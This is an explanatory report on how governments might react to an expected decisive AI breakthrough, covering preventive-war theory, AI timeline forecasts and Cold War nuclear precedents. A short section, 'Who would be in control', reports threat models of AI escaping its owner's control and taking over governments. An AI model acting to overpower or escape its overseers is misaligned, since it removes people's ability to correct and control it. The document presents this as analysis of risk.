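# How governments and publics behave when a decisive AI breakthrough is expected

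## What is a decisive breakthrough, and what does it mean to expect one?

A decisive breakthrough is a technological advance that gives one state a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. Strategists call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Governments have several times believed that they or an enemy were close to such a breakthrough, as with the atomic bomb and later missile defence. In the 2020s the leading candidate is artificial intelligence. People who expect a breakthrough can act years before the technology exists. They may race for it, try to steal or wreck a rival's version, threaten war, strike a deal, become afraid, or carry on as before.

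Nobody has built a decisive AI, so the evidence on how states would respond to one is indirect. It comes from older technologies, from what governments and publics have done about AI so far, and from tabletop exercises, which are role-plays in which participants decide how to respond to an invented crisis.

### The terms

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a decisive strategic advantage as superiority sufficient for overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. Ordinary superiority falls well short of that. The political scientist Weisiger (2025) points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that the United States did not lack military capacity in Iraq or Afghanistan, yet could not impose its preferred form of government on either.

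Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Neither threshold is sharp, and a few writers think AGI has already arrived.

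Recent US government usage has made this harder to follow. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". According to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), the replacement term covers exactly the systems that US law already defines as artificial intelligence, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. For now, a federal document about "SI" may concern a web portal for looking up government services, while researchers still use the term in its older and much stronger sense.

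An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. Rendall and colleagues note that this loop could work through improvements in algorithms and software, in chip quality, and in the capacity to manufacture chips at scale. A related term, recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense means an AI designing and building its own successor with no human help.

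### How AI might confer a decisive advantage

If AI speeds up AI research, a fixed lead in time can become a growing lead in capability. Suppose first that AI capability doubles every twelve months. A rival six months behind stays half a doubling behind for as long as both keep that pace. Now suppose that AI does the research, so that the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six and the third three. When the leader finishes its third doubling, at month 21, the rival is where the leader was at month 15, which is one and a half doublings back, or three times the original gap. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that a lead of months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

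A lead in AI must still become power over other states, and proponents describe three routes.

The first route is new weapons. Amadori and colleagues list novel weapons of mass destruction, huge coordinated drone swarms, machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy, and defences good enough to stop a nuclear retaliation, though whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence is disputed. The second is faster economic growth. If AI can automate key industries, its owner can outproduce everyone else. In a 2023 survey of AI experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half the participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The third is cyber dominance, the ability to disable an opponent's systems, possibly including those it would use to retaliate. Amadori and colleagues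 count cyberweapons among the nearer-term possibilities, which is plausible because software needs no new factories. The routes can also support each other. In Aschenbrenner's account of missile defence, robot factories produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile, so the weapon depends on industrial growth.

A state that got this far could stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force, and might then hold its position indefinitely.

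Weisiger doubts most of this. He argues that war is competitive and armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time. It might have found the German plan for France in 1940, but the plan would still have been a gamble that could have failed if French and British generals had reacted faster. Armies also find counters to new weapons, as both sides in Ukraine did when they used jamming and netting against drones. Firepower destroys equipment so quickly that resupply would limit an AI-run army as it limits any other. On the cyber route, he observes that Russia has not disabled Ukraine despite having every incentive to use its full cyber arsenal, and that an AGI has no reliable way into a computer that its owners keep off every network. Rendall and colleagues report that sceptics doubt the growth route too, because brilliant ideas still have to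 pass through procurement and production.

These objections vary in strength. The lesson from Ukraine depends on both sides innovating at similar speeds, which an intelligence explosion would end. Weisiger is also writing about AGI, while much of the dominance argument concerns superintelligence. His point about resupply is harder to answer, because building drones takes more than intelligence. Much therefore depends on whether a lead in AI would quickly produce a lead in manufacturing, and nobody has evidence on that yet.

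### Acting on a belief

Governments respond to what they think a technology will do, and they can be wrong. Weisiger expects military AI to be destabilising only if leaders accept claims that it will have a larger and more immediate effect than he thinks warranted. Rendall and colleagues argue that fears of a disarming first strike, even if unjustified, might make states quick to strike in a crisis. Leaders can therefore start a race over a false expectation, or dismiss a true one, carry on as before and be unprepared. A government that privately thinks the claims are hype may still have to respond if its rival believes them and starts to build.

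AI makes such misjudgements likely because no one has a good way to measure AI capability, whereas an intelligence service can count planes and missiles. Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments as imprecise and frequently off target. Two governments can therefore look at the same laboratory and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

A government that does expect a decisive breakthrough may race to secure the first-mover advantage, which is whatever a state gains by reaching a technology before its rivals. Racing tends to produce a security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safe makes its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. A government may also try to narrow a rival's lead by copying its work through espionage or slowing it through sabotage. Some strategists propose using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Under their proposal, called mutual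 assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

A state may also attack, either preventively or pre-emptively. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when a state bombs a half-built data centre because it fears what the finished one will do in two years. A pre-emptive attack is made because the state believes its rival is about to strike, as when it fires because it thinks enemy missiles will launch tonight. The preventive motive doesn't require a hostile plan by the rival. It requires only a commitment problem, meaning that a state about to grow stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. The pre-emptive motive belongs to crisis instability, a condition in which each side gains by striking first once a confrontation has begun. Weisiger thinks both kinds of attack are unlikely over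 AGI, to the extent that policymakers share his view of its limits.

Bargaining is the peaceful alternative. Aschenbrenner imagined the United States offering China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for a non-proliferation regime, once an American victory was clear. Rendall and colleagues add that AGI might help monitor arms control agreements.

The public may panic, or those in authority may overreact, often because they fear that the public will panic. This overreaction is called elite panic. The remaining possibility is indifference, which is easy to overlook because it leaves little evidence.

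### Who would be in control

The discussion so far assumes an AI that obeys its owner. Controllable AI reliably does what its owner intends, whether or not those intentions are good for others. Loss of control means AI acting against its owner's intentions in ways the owner cannot stop. A controllable AI is not necessarily a safe one, and a superintelligence that perfectly obeys a hostile state may be the most alarming kind to everyone else.

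Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion largely into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, AI progresses very fast, and the first developer keeps control of it and overpowers everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, progress is also very fast, but humanity loses control of AI and probably dies out or loses its freedom. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without giving any state a decisive advantage or ending civilisation. Many experts hedge between these views.

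The most prominent warnings of late 2026 concern loss of control. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI has overpowered governments and is in control. He sees a high risk of one within three years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

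The two dangers give governments different incentives, because an obedient AI benefits its owner at the rival's expense, while both governments have reason to want a disobedient one stopped. The dangers can also occur together. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he worries China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, after which the American laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models misbehaving (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

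### Who expects a breakthrough, and when

AI companies have expected a decisive breakthrough for some time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) recorded that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In 2026 the statements became more specific. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote in November that superintelligence was very close and that the next twelve months would set humanity's course, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). His main evidence was a reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem in mathematics, by an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude. He argued that AI research demands much less intellect than such a proof.

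AI company leaders have reasons to talk this way, so an outside measurement was more convincing. On 5 November the non-profit evaluator METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It found that scores on the company's capability index had grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, though human researchers still direct the work.

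Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence it found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would give others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research and said it is hard to say by exactly how much.

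Forecasters revised their timelines within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Christiano gives one chance in three that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. These estimates are not independent,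 since Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as their biggest single source and thezvi presents the whole round of revisions as a response to it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts, got a very different answer in April and May, with a median forecast of 2050 for AGI. As Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the institute uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times what a human costs. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining the term. Definitions explain some of the gap, as does the survey's timing, months before METR's findings, but a difference of more than twenty years is too large for these two factors to explain fully.

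Forecasters who expected slower AI progress have recently been less accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, had underestimated it most, along with the general public. Experts were closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. An 18-month record can't settle a question about 2050, but it is evidence against treating the late date as the safe one.

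Naam makes the best empirical case for doubt in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The usual charts track the length of task AI can complete, using tasks a computer can grade. Naam instead used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found that in real, messy work AI can handle only much shorter tasks. At an 80% success rate, the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This does not directly contradict METR, because METR studied only Anthropic and Naam had little data from there. Even Wang concedes that AI still lacks context and know-how, which is roughly where Naam finds it struggling.

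Even the sceptics' odds are substantial. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the two agree that either probability is high enough to justify having a plan. A defence ministry would probably also want a plan for a one-in-five chance that a rival becomes unbeatable. Such forecasts have reached military readers. On 19 November *Defense One*, which covers the US military, published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

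## Why might a state attack before its rival's breakthrough arrives?

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree on who would win ought to settle instead. If one of them would win four times in five, it could take about four-fifths of what they are disputing, and both would avoid the deaths and expense of fighting. The political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments fight anyway in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). First, each knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve and has an incentive to exaggerate both, so they may disagree about who would win. Second, they face a commitment problem, because no court can enforce a bargain between states.

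An expected breakthrough makes the commitment problem acute. The state that is about to grow stronger may sincerely offer its rival a generous permanent settlement, but the rival may doubt that the offer will still hold in two years and decide to fight while it has a reasonable chance of winning. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war even when both governments know everything about each other's strength and aims, so better intelligence would not always prevent it.

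### A worked example

Suppose two states share a prize, such as territory, trade or influence over a region, worth 1 a year for T years. One state is declining because its rival expects a breakthrough next year. The declining state wins with probability p₁ if it goes to war now, and with a lower probability, p₂, if war comes next year. The winner takes the whole prize for the remaining years. Losses from fighting are c₁ for the declining state and c₂ for its rival, where a loss of 1 equals one year of the whole prize.

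By attacking now, the declining state can expect

T·p₁ − c₁.

Peace has to beat that. In the first year the most its rival can give it is everything, which is worth 1. From the second year on, the rival has its breakthrough and could expect (T−1)(1−p₂) − c₂ from a war, so it will refuse any settlement that gives it less. The two states have T−1 left to divide, which means the declining state can keep at most

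(T−1) − [(T−1)(1−p₂) − c₂] = (T−1)·p₂ + c₂.

It keeps the c₂ because its rival would sooner concede that much than pay for a war. The best peace on offer is therefore worth 1 + (T−1)·p₂ + c₂ in total. Attack pays if T·p₁ − c₁ is larger than this, or, after moving the costs to one side, if

T·p₁ − (T−1)·p₂ − 1 > c₁ + c₂.

Suppose the prize lasts ten years, and the declining state has an even chance of winning a war for it now but only a one-in-ten chance after the breakthrough. The left side of the inequality is then 5 − 0.9 − 1 = 3.1, so the declining state gains by attacking unless the two sides' combined losses from war would exceed the value of holding the whole prize for about three years.

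If each side loses 1 by fighting, the declining state can expect 4 from attacking and only 2.9 from the best available peace. Both states would do better if the declining state kept a steady 45% share, which would give it 4.5 over the ten years and its rival 5.5, whereas war gives each of them 4. But in the second year the rival could expect 7.1 from fighting and only 4.95 from keeping the deal, so it would demand new terms, and the declining state can foresee this.

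The result depends heavily on how sure the declining state is that the breakthrough will come. If it thinks the chance is only 20%, its expected odds next year are 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42, and the left side falls to 5 − 3.78 − 1 = 0.22.

| What the declining state expects | Left side of the inequality |
|---|---|
| Breakthrough certain, prize lasts ten years | 3.1 |
| Breakthrough 70% likely | 2.02 |
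| Breakthrough 20% likely | 0.22 |
| Breakthrough 10% likely | −0.14 |
| Breakthrough certain, but prize lasts only three years | 0.3 |

If war has costs of 1 for each state, the declining state would attack only if it thought the breakthrough was at least about 70% likely. Below about 14%, attacking would be a mistake even if war had no costs.

Nuclear weapons also affect the decision, because they make war more destructive. If the prize is worth 1 a year for ten years, the declining state's even chance of winning it is worth 5. If war would do the state more than 5 in damage, it would do better to hand over the entire prize, however certain the breakthrough. But a government that expects its rival to remove it from power will count its own survival as part of the prize, and will tolerate a much more destructive war.

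### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

A state close to a decisive AI breakthrough could try to avert an attack by promising not to exploit its advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain why the United States would struggle to make its adversaries believe such a promise.

America's present conduct is poor evidence of how it would behave once other countries could no longer constrain it. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a government could forfeit a sum as a penalty that would be ruinous today and barely notice. Losing its good reputation would not necessarily deter America either. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if they gained from the breach. Foreign governments usually hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which only works while they still have some leverage.

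Intentions can also change, because elections replace the leaders who made a promise and power may change those who stay. Patell and Guest note that overwhelming dominance would be so far outside any official's experience that adversaries may assume the worst by default.

Washington may not reassure its rivals by saying that private companies, not the government, are building the AI. When DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite.

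They are more hopeful about realistic cases than about this worst one. An adversary may doubt that AI can yield a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. If the adversary gives each of these three propositions an even chance and treats them as independent, it sees a one-in-eight chance of the outcome it fears. In the worked example, that puts the left side at −0.05, so the adversary would not attack. A promise that raised its confidence only a little might therefore be enough. The promise would not need to last forever either, if the adversary expected to catch up eventually.

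### How likely is an attack over AI?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research institute. They ask what would follow politically if rapid progress towards AGI continued, and set aside the technical question of whether it is near.

They use four variables, quoted from their paper in the newsletter Import AI: the characteristics of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available ways to prevent it, the costs of those methods, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. In the worked example, the odds correspond to the size of the shift, the time horizon to its durability, and c₁ and c₂ to the costs.

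The example assumes that winning a war ends the threat permanently, but an attack that destroys data centres and leaves the researchers and their algorithms untouched might delay the rival by only a year. A government that is sure war with its rival is inevitable is choosing between fighting now and fighting later. It expects to suffer the losses of war either way, so they no longer deter it, and it only has to decide when its chances are best.

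Burdette and Demelash expect preventive attacks mainly where a state foresees a large shift that would leave it exposed to a hostile rival, and believes force is a worthwhile way to stop it. An attack over AGI is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. People who expect an intelligence explosion hold roughly these beliefs.

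Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios for how preventive pressure could turn into war and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that an attack is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In the first case, a state that already has AGI attacks a rival that is about to get it. The second case, in which a desperate laggard bombs the leader's data centres, is the one people usually imagine.

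The worked example suggests why this might be so. Suppose the leader would win a war now nine times in ten, but would have only even odds once its rival also had AGI. The left side is then 9 − 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, only slightly more than the 3.1 of a laggard facing certain decline. The two differ more in what they know. The laggard has to act on forecasts, and its 3.1 shrinks to almost nothing if it has little confidence in them. The leader has already seen the technology work. It may also expect its AGI to protect it from retaliation, which would reduce the harm it expects from a war. But a leader whose advantage was growing every month might see no need to attack.

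Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a number, though for a different event. A researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, he asks whether China would stop the United States from building superintelligence alone, which is what the MAIM proposal predicts. He breaks the prediction into three steps:

- China expects that American superintelligence would almost totally disempower it, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. He gives this about 70%.
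- If so, China takes action that sets American AI back by at least six months. He gives this about 60%.
- If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60% as well.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the two countries step back from war. The first two steps alone imply a 42% chance that China attacks American AI development effectively. In two-fifths of those cases, or about 17% overall, the United States does not back down. War would most likely arise from these cases, although Delaney also considers the possibility that America continues its work in hardened underground data centres.

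Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity: cyberattacks on training runs, covert sabotage, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear detonations. He thinks each is much less likely than the milder ones. He treats his three steps as largely independent, but acknowledges that China will be less willing to attack if it expects a fierce response.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a US race to superintelligence also give rivals a reason to attack. People who favor racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument. If they hold, China and Russia can also see that an American project would threaten them,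 including their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and would rationally consider attacking it before it is finished. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a prospect that would worry planners in Beijing or Moscow.

Katzke and Futerman recognise that full-scale nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. They think an adversary might still gamble on a limited attack, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war. The attack would be meant to destroy enough data centres and chip factories to erase the American lead.

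They see only three ways for America to race without a significant risk of being attacked. Its adversaries might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then those adversaries would not be racing and America would have less reason to. America might keep the project secret, which they think unlikely because it would need so much energy and so many buildings and researchers. Or China might think its own chances of winning were good enough that it did not need to attack, but that implies a race too close to leave any spare time for safety. Good security makes the problem worse in one respect, because adversaries who cannot keep up by stealing the work have more reason to destroy it.

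Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q can expect 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so restraint is better whenever q is above one in nine. With these payoffs, even rough verification would give a state enough confidence to hold back.

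The argument depends on the chosen numbers, however. If racing alone were worth 12, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they think the winner would have to survive a possible war, a possible loss of control of its AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Similarly, Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment can create conditions for cooperation in his model of the race.

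### Which assumptions divide them

Patell and Guest say that writers on preventive conflict over AI "vary dramatically" in how likely they think it is, and they place Burdette and Demelash's work at the low extreme. Part of the gap between that work and Delaney's exists because they estimate different things. Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely, while Delaney gives a 42% chance of an effective Chinese attack. Both could be right if most such attacks would be hacking or deniable sabotage. Katzke and Futerman give no probability. Their claim is conditional on superintelligence being decisive, so someone who doubts that premise can accept their reasoning and still expect peace.

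The deepest disagreement is over whether a state with superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival. If it could not, the rival would have much less reason to attack in advance. Katzke and Futerman assume it could, because the argument for racing depends on it. Delaney thinks neutralising a nuclear arsenal would be very hard, possibly even for an early superintelligence, and an incomplete strike could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. This is one of his reasons for putting the first step at 70% rather than higher.

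Fearon, the theorist most associated with the commitment problem, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. The tasks are so complex, nobody could test the system under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, randomise its movements or choose other delivery systems. He therefore doubts that AI would produce the kind of shift in power that causes the commitment problem between nuclear powers. He worries more that AGI will help small groups to make weapons of mass destruction.

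In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that a government that merely fears a disarming strike could still attack to prevent it. Fearon's argument therefore lowers the risk only if leaders in Beijing, Moscow and Washington accept it.

Katzke and Futerman also differ from Delaney on escalation. In the example, the certainty of nuclear war rules out an attack, but a small chance of it might not. If a limited strike carried a one-in-twenty risk of a nuclear war costing each side 20, it would add only 1 to each side's expected costs. Attacking would still be worthwhile with a left side of 3.1, provided that the strike's other costs were low and it settled as much as a war would. Katzke and Futerman's case depends on an adversary who reasons like this and trusts its own estimate of the risk. Delaney is more cautious about direct strikes on American soil, which he thinks China would expect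 to provoke fierce retaliation. He points out that nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a major direct conflict, and that striking an adversary's civilian AI projects is far outside current norms.

Whether an attack would achieve anything is also disputed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence on the other side's progress would probably be too poor to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Delaney counters that computing power is currently concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage. He accepts that red lines are unclear and that America could advance in steps too small to provoke a response, but he thinks ambiguity can also deter. NATO has never announced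 exactly what would make it shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if it knew NATO would do nothing.

These two positions may differ little in practice. An attacker that only wants to delay the programme by six months could aim at a few large training sites, while one that wants to end it would need to hit every target and have good intelligence about them. The six-month attack is easier and more plausible, but it solves much less, because the attacker would face the same decision again six months later, against a rival that had by then dispersed its computers.

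A gradual breakthrough could make an attack less likely or more likely. It gives the declining state less reason to attack, because each year's loss is small enough for its rival to compensate with concessions, but it also gives that state more time to notice the shift and organise an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a slow path to dominance would let the losing states intervene well before their rival achieved it. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years is the dangerous case, because a very fast one might catch China unawares and a very slow one might never give America a decisive lead. If AI research accelerates as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest it might, the world could be entering that range. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that current AI methods will lead to superintelligence. That doubt would keep the peace for a while, but could make a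 late realisation more dangerous.

It isn't clear, then, whether governments should want their rivals to be better informed. Import AI argues that people who explain to policymakers how powerful AI may become also encourage the beliefs that make an attack more likely. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon and Mueller, thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows what the other side has. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would give governments consistent expectations. This would help prevent wars that start from misjudgement, but not wars that start from a commitment problem, where an accurate picture of the rival's progress is what alarms the declining state.

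These writers disagree about which state is more likely to attack. Katzke and Futerman, like Delaney, mostly picture China attacking an American project, though Delaney adds that the roles could be reversed and that Russia may have more reason to attack than China because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Burdette and Demelash find that the state that gets AGI first is the more likely attacker, and that it is more likely to attack after its breakthrough, when its rival is about to catch up. If the United States wins the race, Washington would have to decide whether to start a preventive war.

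## Have states attacked to stop a rival's decisive weapon?

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own, but it did not attack. Other governments have since bombed rivals' nuclear programmes, and more have considered doing so. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, written before the recent strikes on Iran, counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities or materials since 1941. Most took place during wars already under way.

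### The American atomic monopoly

After 1945 many American military planners discussed striking first at an enemy that seemed to threaten a strategic air attack. The military historian Gentile notes that leaders were often cryptic about the idea because it conflicted with an American ideal of never attacking first.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He expected Moscow to give way, but admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that nobody can make such a threat without being ready to have the bluff called. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had worked on the atomic bomb, thought war with the Soviet Union was almost inevitable. According to an obituary in *Life* magazine, he said in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask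 why not today.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Paul Nitze of the State Department then led the team that wrote NSC-68, a review of national strategy, between February and April 1950. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, he thought the prospect of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. His team estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by mid-1954 and could then seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack.

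Nitze's team still rejected preventive war. They doubted that American bombing would make the Kremlin surrender, thought the Soviet army could dominate most of Eurasia anyway, and expected many Americans to find an unprovoked attack repugnant. They recommended a large military build-up instead. They did accept pre-emption, and wanted American forces to be ready to strike before an imminent Soviet attack landed, if possible.

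The military case for attacking the Soviet Union was weaker than America's nuclear advantage suggests. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to deliver them, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way missions. An attack would have been fairly safe for Americans at home, but the United States might have lost Western Europe.

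The argument became public in August 1950, during the Korean War. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him, and President Truman said in a broadcast that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

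The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that senior officials took the idea more seriously, and for longer, than these public rebukes suggest. They saw their nuclear lead as an asset that lost value every year. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered, in a memorandum to his Secretary of State, whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this was contrary to the nation's principles, and later that year Eisenhower's official policy ruled out preventive war. Trachtenberg also found that the changing balance affected decisions short of preventive war. American leaders were cautious in 1950, when they felt unready,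 and much more willing to escalate in Korea by 1953, after they had rearmed.

### China's bomb

According to one of his advisers, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what Kennedy and Johnson considered doing about it.

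American officials worried less about a Chinese nuclear attack than about the political effects of a Chinese bomb. A State Department report of 1961 predicted that a successful test would make communism look like the system of the future and lead neighbouring states to accommodate Beijing. One official proposed helping India to test a bomb first, to lessen the shock of a Chinese test. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused, because he saw no way to reverse course once America began to spread nuclear weapons.

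In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent civilian officials a list of ways to coerce China into signing a nuclear test ban. The list ranged from propaganda, sabotage and a naval blockade to air strikes on nuclear facilities and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. It also included a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border. In a covering note, General Curtis LeMay called overt military force "unrealistic", because China could sign under duress and then cheat, and an American attack could escalate.

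LeMay thought Soviet cooperation would greatly improve the odds of success, and Kennedy tried to get it. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow explore whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He replied that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, since the countries without them shouted the loudest.

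Kennedy also discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. He asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the nuclear complex at Baotou without being shot down, and said he wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Meanwhile, the Pentagon prepared a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many sorties that the Joint Chiefs suggested looking at a nuclear strike on the same targets.

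Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, carried out the first civilian study of whether an attack would do more good than harm in 1963 and 1964. His conclusions were much less alarming than Kennedy's. He expected China to remain cautious, because America could strike Chinese territory but China could not strike America's. He thought a raid would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years. It might miss facilities that American intelligence had not found, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. China could also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

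On 15 September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than make an unprovoked attack alone. They would still consider an attack if the United States and China were already fighting. Johnson was running for re-election on a peace platform and wanted to avoid a wider war over Vietnam. His officials approached Moscow again about joint action, and the Soviet ambassador replied that he took a Chinese bomb for granted.

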